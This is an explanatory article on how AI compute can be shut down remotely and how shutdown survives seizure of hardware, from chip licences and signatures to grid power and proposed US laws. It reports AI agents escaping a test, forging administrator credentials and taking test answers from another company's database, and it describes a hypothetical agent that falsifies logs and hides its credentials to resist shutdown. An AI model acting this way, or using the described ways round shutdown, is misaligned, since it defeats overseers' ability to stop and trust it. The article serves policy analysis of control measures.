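# Remote shutdown of AI compute: who may order it, and how it survives seizure of the hardware

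## Shutdown of AI compute: the parties, the threats and the basic terms

Remote shutdown of AI compute means stopping the computers that train or run an artificial intelligence system without being in the room with them. "Compute" means processing power and the hardware that supplies it. Governments, AI developers and researchers have proposed shutdown methods for emergencies such as an AI system attacking other computers without instruction, or chips turning up in a country barred from buying them. Some methods are in daily use. For example, a cloud company can suspend a customer's account in seconds. Others, such as a circuit inside the chip that halts it when permission expires, exist only as designs.

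The hardware at issue is the AI cluster. Its basic unit is the accelerator, a chip specialised for AI computation, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Manufacturers mount several accelerators in a server with an ordinary processor and memory. Operators then fill racks with servers and connect them by network links fast enough for thousands of chips to share one calculation. Without cooling, the chips slow down and then halt. Power comes from the grid, usually with backup batteries or generators on site. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leading developer training on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators.

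Operators normally stop an AI system in software, by ending the program. These software controls run on the same machines as the system, so anyone who gains administrator rights over those machines can rewrite the controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that controls built into hardware are probably harder to tamper with, and that they "travel with" the chip whoever owns it. Such controls could also be narrow in scope, because high-end data-centre AI chips made up, by the paper's estimate, fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

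Training a leading model takes a huge cluster, but the finished model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and a copy can run on far fewer chips. Shutting down one cluster ends a training run there, but a model already in use stops only when every machine running a copy stops. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* makes the same point, that "there's no single plug to pull" when powerful systems are spread across many computers.

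### Three roles behind the phrase "kill switch"

Remote shutdown of AI compute involves three roles. The ordering authority decides on a shutdown. The executing party has the technical means to carry it out. The physical holder possesses the hardware, lawfully or not. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) calls the executing party the "intervention owner" and notes that it may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

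An episode from June 2026 shows how different parties can order a shutdown, carry it out and hold the hardware. The US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department was the ordering authority and Anthropic the executing party. If a model of this kind runs on servers in a rented data centre, the data-centre company is a third party, the physical holder, which neither gives the order nor carries it out. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer, which went well beyond what the order required. The order concerned only access to the models and did not require anyone to turn off chips.

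The authorised operator is the person or body that can order the machines to stop or permit them to run, either because the machines are designed to accept its instructions or because the law obliges others to obey them. An operator may have only one of these kinds of authority. For example, a statute can empower an official whose instructions no machine recognises, or a chip can accept instructions from a company that no statute mentions. The means to stop a system may also exist without the lawful authority to use them quickly, as with electrical power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control.

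### Stop commands and dead man's switches

A stop command is a message sent over a network to equipment that acts on it. This works well when whoever physically holds the equipment cooperates. But a holder who wants the machines to keep running can unplug the outside connection, block the sender or replace the software that receives the command, and the sender may never learn which of these happened.

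A dead man's switch stops a machine unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. The name comes from the railways, where a train's brakes come on if the driver lets go of a handle. A holder who disconnects the machine from the network blocks new permissions, so the machine eventually stops. In the chip proposals, the permissions are usage licences, which are signed digital messages (not legal licences) that let a chip run for a limited time or amount of work. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, describes the simplest form of the idea, in which a government or an international regulator renews the licences periodically and cuts off a user by refusing the next one.

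This design can stop chips by accident, because a chip stops whether its permission was refused or lost. A severed cable or a failed licence server would stop a hospital's machines as well as a smuggler's. Deliberate stops are also delayed. If each permission lasts a week, a chip that received one this morning can run for another week after a decision today to withhold the next. Cutting the period to an hour makes stops faster but accidental ones more frequent. A holder who cannot keep the chip running by blocking a message also has good reason to disable the part of the chip that checks for permission.

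### Keys, signatures and where they live

Either method fails if an impostor can send the messages. The standard protection is the digital signature. The party that issues orders or permissions generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can give to anyone and which manufacturers can build into every chip. To sign a message, a computer combines the message with the private key and produces a further number, the signature:

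signature = Sign(private key, message)

The chip then runs its own check:

Verify(public key, message, signature) = yes or no

The check passes only if the signature came from the matching private key and nobody has altered the message since. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computation, so thieves who dismantle a chip and read its public key cannot forge a permission. They could try to replace that key with one of their own. To prevent this, one design reviewed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) hardwires the public key into the chip's read-only memory.

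A signature alone does not show that a message is recent. Someone who recorded last month's genuine permission could replay it to the chip, or replay an old stop command to shut down a rival's machines. A nonce, a number used only once, prevents this. The chip sends a random number with its request, and the authoriser (the holder of the private key that signs usage licences) includes that number in the signed reply. The chip rejects any reply that carries a different number.

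Some of these checks run in firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. An attacker who can install altered firmware can delete those checks, so some chips start only firmware that has a valid signature. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already does this, using keys that the manufacturer fuses onto the chip.

The private key also needs protection. Organisations keep valuable keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and signs with it without revealing it. Intruders on the office network cannot steal the key, but if they gain permission to send the module instructions, they can make it sign anything. An official who pressures the staff can do the same. A valid signature proves which key was used, but not whether the person who used it acted lawfully or freely. This is one reason some proposals require several key holders to sign together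 (a quorum).

### Who might take control of the machines

Seizure means gaining physical control of the hardware against the authorised operator's will, through theft, force, insider action or government taking. The new holder's aim matters as much as its identity. It may want to keep the machines running, restart stopped machines, copy the model on them, or switch off machines that belong to someone else. An off-switch helps against the first two aims, but it has no effect on a copy already moved elsewhere, and it makes switching off someone else's machines easier.

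Smugglers want working chips. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 accelerators from a reseller through a Malaysian shell company, placed them in a data centre in Malaysia so that inspectors would see nothing amiss, and then sent them on to China. CNAS adds that exporters and US officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip after export, so in a case like this they would not know where to send a stop command. A thief who takes a single server may instead want the weights stored on it, and in that case a shutdown the next day comes too late.

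Insiders already have badges and passwords. A technician can restart a stopped system, copy a model or remove a server from its rack. An employee with access to the signing equipment can issue permissions or stop commands that every chip will accept as genuine.

An operator may also refuse an order. This is not strictly seizure, since no hardware changes hands, but the ordering authority faces much the same problem because whoever controls the building, the staff and the generators wants the machines to stay on. Colgan and colleagues expect the courts to be the realistic route to a shutdown in that case. They regard cutting grid power as a weak fallback at best, and cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

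The host government, meaning the state where the cluster is located, can compel the operator or occupy the site. It might want to keep running machines that a foreign authority has ordered off, to obtain the model, or to shut down a service that other countries rely on. It can also give engineers months in a laboratory with the chips, which few of the other parties can do. O'Gara and colleagues accordingly write that protection against tampering may have to hold against attackers "up to and including state-level actors". Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that gives one party the power to disable compute remotely, because that party would gain leverage over them.

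An AI system cannot physically seize hardware, but it could gain control of a cluster by paying or deceiving people, or through the cluster's own management software. In July 2026, AI agents forged administrator credentials inside OpenAI's research systems and gained administrator rights over part of the software that manages its workloads, according to the company's technical report. Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious actors "or even misaligned autonomous AI systems" might use a remote disabling mechanism against computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses or risks to human safety.

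### From the 2024 chip proposals to the July 2026 breach

Two publications early in 2024 brought the idea of chips that need permission to run into policy debate. The first was CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), which proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from working unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The main near-term purpose was to enforce export controls against smuggled chips. CNAS judged that much of the necessary technology was already on the market, but that commercial versions generally could not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop versions that could.

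Sastry and colleagues followed in February with a similar mechanism, in which a regulator periodically renews a signed certificate on the chip, and the chip stops or slows down if the certificate expires. They were more guarded, calling such enforcement "highly speculative" and remote shutdown perhaps warranted only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Two years later, Ansari still describes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

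A software incident brought the subject to wider public attention. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an internal test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The test measured how well they could exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through an intermediary server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to take solutions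 from the company's production database.

OpenAI's later technical report gives a timetable of the detection and shutdown. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity from one of these tests, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The breach of Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July, connected it with the breach on 20 July, and began halting the tests that day. It stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same model family, which it had identified only after reporting that the rest had been shut down.

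According to OpenAI, the models were trying to get test answers, and the company contained them mostly through software and account controls. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether a chip-level switch would work. But it shows that finding every running copy takes time, even for a company acting on its own systems, and that the decision to stop can go wrong before any technical step begins. OpenAI now plans to have tools that halt whole classes of tests at once and clearer rules on who may pause a system and who may approve its return.

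Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cited the breach as evidence of the danger. But the breach did not prompt the bill, whose posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face said anything in public, as Virtualization & Cloud Review reported in *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). More proposals followed over the autumn. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, found it still unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Colgan and colleagues objected that the proposals focused on who should decide and neglected how the decision would be carried out.

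## How a running cluster is stopped, from user accounts to electrical power

An AI system can be stopped at several points, from user accounts to the power line outside the building. In their white paper from Brown University, Colgan and colleagues arrange the options in six levels, with electrical power last because cutting it is the least precise and most costly measure.

| Rung | Action | Who carries it out |
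|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or deployer (the firm putting the system to use) |
| 2 | Disconnect the system voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator |
| 5 | Compel others to cut the network | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator (a landlord for other firms' machines) |
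| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government |

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort the options by "intervention level", the layer of technology a measure acts on. The levels include chips, buildings, software and communications, and they do not form a sequence. Each level has narrow and broad actions. At the network level, for example, an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many.

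The two schemes differ most over cutting electrical power. The Brown ladder, by Colgan and colleagues, treats it as the bluntest tool, whereas the CSET guide, by Feldgoise and colleagues, counts disconnecting a single chip as a narrow action and disconnecting a whole data centre as a broad one. The CSET guide also covers more kinds of incident. Colgan and colleagues consider only systems that have escaped human control, and ask what options remain when gentler measures fail. Feldgoise and colleagues include a criminal misusing a commercial model, where blocking the person's internet address or account may be enough. They advise officials to look for the least disruptive action that would halt the incident, and to establish who controls that action, how to reach them and how to verify that it worked.

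### Revoking accounts and credentials

A credential is a password, key or digital token that a program presents to show that it may use a service. If the provider cancels the credential, the service refuses the program's next request.

An AI company can cancel one customer's access to a model and leave the model running for everyone else. A firm that uses an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with software tools) can cancel the credentials the agent uses to reach email, databases and rented servers. The model still runs, but the agent's requests to those services fail. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product for this called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account.

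Closing the account an agent uses is usually the least disruptive way to stop it, though closing a company account also halts every other automated task that depends on it. Programs that the agent has already started on other machines keep running. Some services issue tokens that stay valid until they expire, so access can continue for minutes or hours after the account is closed.

Revocation fails when the agent holds credentials that no human knows about. Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired and used such credentials, and the agents in OpenAI's July breach forged theirs. A provider can cancel every credential and issue new ones, but this locks out legitimate users until they receive theirs. Revocation is also limited when a company's agent runs on another firm's model, because the company can take its agent offline but has no control over the model (Goryachev 2026,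 *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*).

### Stopping the model

The developer can stop the model and leave the chips on for other work. On a large cluster, scheduling software assigns jobs to chips, and an engineer tells it to end every job that has the model loaded and not to start any more. The weights remain in storage, so the developer can restart the model later, and an interrupted training run can resume from its last saved copy.

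Stopping the model cuts off all its users at once. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that this could disrupt daily operations at businesses around the world and advises them to plan for it. A developer can limit the damage by moving customers to an older model, as long as it does not have the same fault.

A developer cannot stop copies of its model on machines it does not control, whether it published them, licensed them to a customer or lost them to a thief. These copies are also hard to find, because a model can run at small sites. Colgan and colleagues observe that such sites outnumber the big training centres and draw less attention.

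### Closing the facility and cutting its network

The data-centre operator can shut down the servers or cut their power. In a colocation building the operator usually cannot log in to a tenant's machines, but it can unplug their cables and open the circuit breakers that feed them. It can do this without affecting other tenants if it knows which racks are involved. Otherwise it may have to shut down a whole room or building, including any hospital or bank systems inside.

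Colgan and colleagues list three obstacles at this level: the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could overcome a refusal but would take time. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) reports that the legal process for disconnecting a data centre could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere.

If the operator will not act, the authorities can try to cut the building's network connections. A large data centre typically has fibre connections from several carriers, so cutting it off completely requires action by all of them and sometimes by the internet exchanges where networks meet. Colgan and colleagues warn that missing even one path is a problem, and they describe the legal powers to compel these firms as ill-suited, untested or both.

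A network cut stops an agent from reaching outside victims and customers from reaching the model, but it does not stop the computation. A training run whose data is already in the building can continue, and so can someone who holds the hardware and works on site. The cut also blocks any stop command that would have travelled over the same connection, so an authority that wants to use both should send the command first and confirm that the machines have stopped before cutting the network.

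Isolating one building also does not help against a system that has spread to many countries. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined shutting down the entire internet in that case. Such a shutdown would disrupt essential functions everywhere and would probably be incomplete.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches an accelerator through a chain of equipment. Breaking this chain stops the chip only if no other source supplies power between the break and the chip. A typical chain runs as follows.

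1. A high-voltage line brings power to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. The utility can disconnect the site by opening a circuit breaker here or further up the line.
2. Switchgear inside the site connects the building either to the grid or to its own generators.
3. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) stands between the switchgear and the computers. When the incoming voltage dips, it switches the computers to batteries.
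4. The generators, usually diesel, start if the outage continues. The batteries need to last only until then.
5. Distribution units divide the supply among rows and racks, and power strips in each rack feed the servers. Operators can switch many of these strips remotely, one outlet at a time.

Uninterruptible power supplies come in several designs. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes central units of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) and units of 3 to 4 kilowatts inside individual racks. A third design has no battery and uses a heavy spinning flywheel to carry the load until a clutch connects and starts a diesel engine.

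In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes what happens in a data centre when the grid falters. A switch operates within a fraction of one AC cycle, the batteries take over, the generators receive a signal to start, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". A utility that opened its breaker to stop an AI system would set off the same sequence, because the equipment responds to a loss of voltage whatever the cause.

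### Data centres that lost the grid and kept running

Colgan and colleagues cite events in which data centres lost grid power but kept running. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest concentration of data centres, has had at least four such events since 2024.

On 10 July 2024 a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's automatic controls tried repeatedly to reconnect it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid, all of it from data centres, 60 of them according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. The data centres' own controls had moved them to backup power, and NERC found that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of them. Many sites count disturbances, and after three within about a minute they switch to backup and stay there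 until someone reconnects them by hand, which is why about 1,260 MW did not return for hours.

A similar event followed on 17 February 2025. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, puts the event at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The largest event came on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW of the almost 100,000 MW the system had been supplying.

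In these three cases the data centres' own protective settings disconnected them from the grid, and power was available again almost at once. A substation fire in Loudoun County in summer 2025 came closer to a deliberate disconnection, because it cut the supply outside the data centres. Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing the state's environmental agency, that the data centres served by the substation used backup power for several days.

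The US government now relies on this ability. During the heatwaves of 2026, the Energy Department issued emergency orders allowing grid operators to push data centres onto their own generators. By July it had issued six such orders for PJM alone since May, according to Spotlight PA (2026). These orders, like the Texas rules for large electricity users, are meant to protect everyone else's supply by taking data centres off the grid while their computers keep running.

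An authority that wanted the computers off would therefore have to keep the generators from running as well. It could order the operator not to start them, but an operator willing to obey could simply turn off the servers instead. It could also block fuel deliveries and wait for the tanks to run dry, which could take days.

Some planned sites will have no grid connection, so a utility could not cut their power. Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, describes a gas-powered, off-grid data centre of 7.6 gigawatts that Amazon is developing in West Texas and another of about 2 gigawatts that Microsoft is developing with the oil company Chevron 30 miles away. To cut power to sites like these, an outside authority would have to stop the gas supply or shut down the power plant.

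A sudden disconnection also affects other users of the grid. When a large load disconnects, generators briefly produce too much power, and frequency and voltage rise. The second wave of departures in July 2026 shows how one group of data centres can push its neighbours onto backup power. PJM reported no significant harm to reliability that day and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. Its staff had no warning, though, which they would have in a planned disconnection. NERC also warns that a large load returning all at once can disturb the grid again.

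### The emergency power-off control

The emergency power-off control inside the building cuts the computers off from backup power. It is usually a covered button near the exit of a computer room, meant for fires and electrical accidents. It opens breakers between the uninterruptible power supply and the computers, so neither the batteries nor the generators can supply them. If the racks also contain small battery units, the circuit has to switch those off separately, or the servers will run until those batteries are empty.

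The emergency power-off button stops everything in the room within moments, including other tenants' machines, and gives programs no time to save their work. Some operators do without one because an accidental press is so disruptive. The button normally works over dedicated wiring and must be pressed by someone on site, which protects it from hackers and from an AI system that has taken over the management software. It also means the button can't be used for remote shutdown. Whoever holds the building decides whether anyone presses it, and can turn the power back on afterwards.

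### An agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how the upper rungs can fail. A developer licenses a leading model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial hacking and defence work and runs it as an agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people responding to it.

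- **Detection** fails because the agent supplies the firm with falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.
- **Revoking credentials** fails because the agent has created new ones under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list.
- **Shutting down the model** fails because the developer has no operational control. Its licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but the developer cannot reach the modified agent or the hardware it runs on.

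The data-centre operator could still cut power to the leased racks, since it has the technical means and the hardware is in a known place. But it would be acting against a paying customer whose own records appear to be in order, so it might well wait for a court order. If it refused, the authorities could turn to the carriers or the utility, but they would face the problems with missed connections and backup power described above. The outcome in this case depends mainly on how quickly someone can persuade or compel the operator.

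Colgan and colleagues argue that so many safeguards could fail together because a capable system could cause the failures deliberately. It could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or take over the computers that would carry it out. This is a fair argument about a system that is actively resisting, but it is weaker for ordinary faults, where one of the early measures will usually work.

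The paper lists five ways in which an order to cut power could fail even if the authorities reach the sixth rung. They include the difficulty of finding the hardware, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap News describes the problem as primarily legal, since grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people far away. The Virginia events suggest that the technical obstacle is just as serious, because a data centre's generators would still start even if a new law let the utility disconnect it within minutes.

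The imagined agent also stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and they acknowledge that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. Shutting down one site works only if

time to detect + time to order + time to carry out < time to re-establish elsewhere

A court case lengthens the second term, and backup power lengthens the third. In OpenAI's July breach, the first term was the longest. OpenAI began halting its tests a week after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, even though it owned the models and needed nobody's permission.

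### Who may stop a system inside an AI company

Developers control the fastest measures, so it matters which of their employees may use them and how sure those employees must be before acting. After the breach, 31 members of Congress sent OpenAI more than 23 questions, and the company replied on 2 September 2026. According to Goryachev, OpenAI wrote that automated alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who have 30 minutes to check whether an alert is genuine. Greg Casar, one of the two representatives who led the inquiry, called the company's unwillingness to provide information "deeply concerning".

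Axios reports that an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous, and that staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. In June, on-call staff had let a flagged run continue. The new rule would not prevent that mistake, because staff can still wrongly dismiss an alert and let the run go on. It does help when nobody answers the alert or when staff are unsure whether it is a false alarm.

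The 30 minutes cover only the checking. Goryachev notes that OpenAI has not said how long it takes to get from the first alert to a stopped agent. The company says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this judgement when it already knew the signs of the incident.

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". This would remove the delay for human checking, but a human might have recognised a false alarm. Automatic stops are easier to justify for internal tests, where a mistaken pause wastes some computing time, than for a model that hospitals use, where it could do real harm.

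Anthropic has put more effort into whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than into automatic shutdown, Axios reports. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, hold up risky actions and alert staff. The company tested the monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. These results come from the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced, so current monitors may do better. Even so, a fast stop procedure is not enough, because nobody will start it for an attack that the monitor has missed.

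Companies also do not agree on how serious an incident must be before they act. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that the industry's published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear threshold for an emergency response. An engineer with the authority to stop a model may therefore have to decide within half an hour whether the evidence justifies cutting off every customer.

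## Who may order a shutdown in United States law and bills

No law in the United States yet expressly gives an official the power to shut down a dangerous AI system. Members of Congress and advisers to California's governor have proposed such powers. Two existing powers, over exports and electricity, can block access to a model or disconnect a data centre, though legislators wrote them for other purposes. How any of these powers would work in an emergency depends on who gives the order, who must obey it, what triggers it, how the recipient can tell that it is genuine, who reviews it, and what the penalty is for disobeying it.

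| Measure | What it provides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers must be able to stop their own models | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of Homeland Security may order a stop | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers must install an emergency off-switch | One senator blocked fast passage in September 2026 |
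| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | State may order an immediate shutdown | Recommendations only |
| Federal export controls | Commerce Department may restrict foreign access to a model | In force; used in June 2026 |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Utilities may cut off very large power users in a grid emergency | In force since 2025 |

### California's vetoed "full shutdown" duty

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill would have required developers to have a written safety and security protocol and the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a model. This duty applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant halting the training, the model and any modified versions of it, but only where the developer controlled them.

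SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut off the machines a customer was using to train or run models. The federal bill of 2026 has no equivalent requirement.

SB 1047 would have left shutdown decisions to developers, and no official could have ordered one. Developers would have had to write down the conditions in which they would shut down a model, and the state attorney general could have sued those that broke the rules. Because the same company would have made the decision and controlled the off-switch, a procedure for authenticating orders was largely unnecessary.

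Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. The following year he signed a milder law, SB 53. A California Assembly analysis of a draft of that law described its shutdown provision as "a disclosure requirement only". The draft would have required developers to report on their ability to shut down a model, but not to have that ability.

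### Who orders and who obeys under the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would move the shutdown decision from the company to the federal government. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists the bill as H.R. 9917. The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order and would have to act through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's computer-security arm. The Secretary would also have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order, and no judge would have to approve it in advance.

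A company must obey if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, or it operates a larger system that includes one.
- It offers that AI system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

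Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The rest would have to maintain the technical means to stop the model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill gives the Secretary 90 days to issue rules, and this duty would begin only once they were issued.

The bill's list of required capabilities does not include training, which SB 1047 covered expressly. An order to shut down the "technology" might cover a training run. But the bill applies only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and a developer could argue that a partly trained model had not yet reached that figure.

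The conditions all concern the business of offering a model. A firm that only owns chips or runs a data centre does not meet them, so the Secretary could not order it to cut a tenant's power. A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model through its own service might meet them, but only because it sells the model.

Colgan and colleagues imagine a case that shows the drawback of this choice, in which a mid-sized firm runs a modified hacking agent on leased machines. The original developer would probably have to obey the Secretary, but would have no access to the agent. The firm running the agent would have access, but no duty to obey unless it earned $500 million a year from the system. The data-centre operator could cut the power within minutes, but the bill places no duty on it.

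The same gap affects models with published weights, because an order to the developer would not reach downloaded copies.

The revenue condition could also leave out new entrants. A company that launched its first model in March would have no revenue from the previous year, however capable the model was. An established company might argue that "such technology" means a single model, so that each new release stays outside the law until the following January or later.

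The Secretary could close some of these gaps without returning to Congress. The bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems by rule within 90 days and every year thereafter, considering, among other factors, how developers make their weights available. This flexibility suits a fast-moving technology, but it means that the $100 million and $500 million figures could change and that the Secretary, who gives the orders, would also help decide who must obey them. A future Secretary might try to include data-centre operators, though a court could well find that this stretched the definition too far.

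### Which incidents would trigger an order

The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The AI Kill Switch Act recognises four kinds, and counts them only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
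- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill gives examples of lost control, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions, subverts its monitoring or gains access to its own weights without permission. The general definition is wider and could cover an office assistant that deletes files its user wanted to keep, since the assistant has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The main safeguard against overreaction is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

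The emergency power is therefore broader than its sponsors describe, though narrower in one respect. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presents the bill as a way to slow or stop systems "that can cause catastrophic harm", but most of the listed incidents require no harm. The power also depends on an incident that has already happened, so a model that could cause a catastrophe but has not yet misbehaved does not qualify. The phrase "credible risk" appears in a passage on graduated responses, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version, which the Secretary should consider when writing rules about companies' technical capabilities.

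Lieu's office says the bill addresses two events from the summer of 2026. The first was the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June. By the office's account, the models' hacking abilities were so advanced that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to stop them. If so, the department was concerned about what the models could do, not anything they had done. None of the four kinds of incident covers capabilities alone, so the Secretary probably could not have used the emergency power in June.

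OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July is harder to classify because it began inside a test. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws. OpenAI's test of its models' hacking skills fit this description at first. OpenAI could argue that everything the models did was part of one test, and that the bill's undefined phrase "other structured testing" covers whatever the definition of red-teaming does not.

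The Secretary could reply that the environment stopped being controlled when the models reached the internet, and that Hugging Face's production database was never part of a test. This seems the better reading, because the exclusion is meant to let developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without setting off a federal emergency, and a break-in at another company falls outside that purpose.

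Even on that reading, the Secretary would have to show which kind of incident had occurred. The models were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI intended them to do well on it, so the company could say that only their methods were unintended. The models also forged administrator credentials, which would give the Secretary a stronger case, because the bill's examples of lost control include altering safety restrictions without authorisation.

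The wording matters beyond this one case. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If such escapes are a common way for AI systems to cause trouble, a bill meant to stop these systems should state plainly that the exclusion does not apply outside the test environment.

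The Secretary also has to find out about an incident, and the bill gives companies 15 days to report one after they become aware of it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach a day after tracing it to its own models, but under the bill it could have waited two weeks longer. A system that copies itself to other machines could spread widely in that time.

### From the order to the appeal

The bill does not require any means of authenticating an order, such as a signature, a particular channel or a call back to a known number. A company that received a shutdown order by email would have to decide for itself whether the message came from the Secretary. It could face heavy fines for ignoring a genuine order, but a criminal, a rival or a hostile state could use a forged one to make it cut off its customers.

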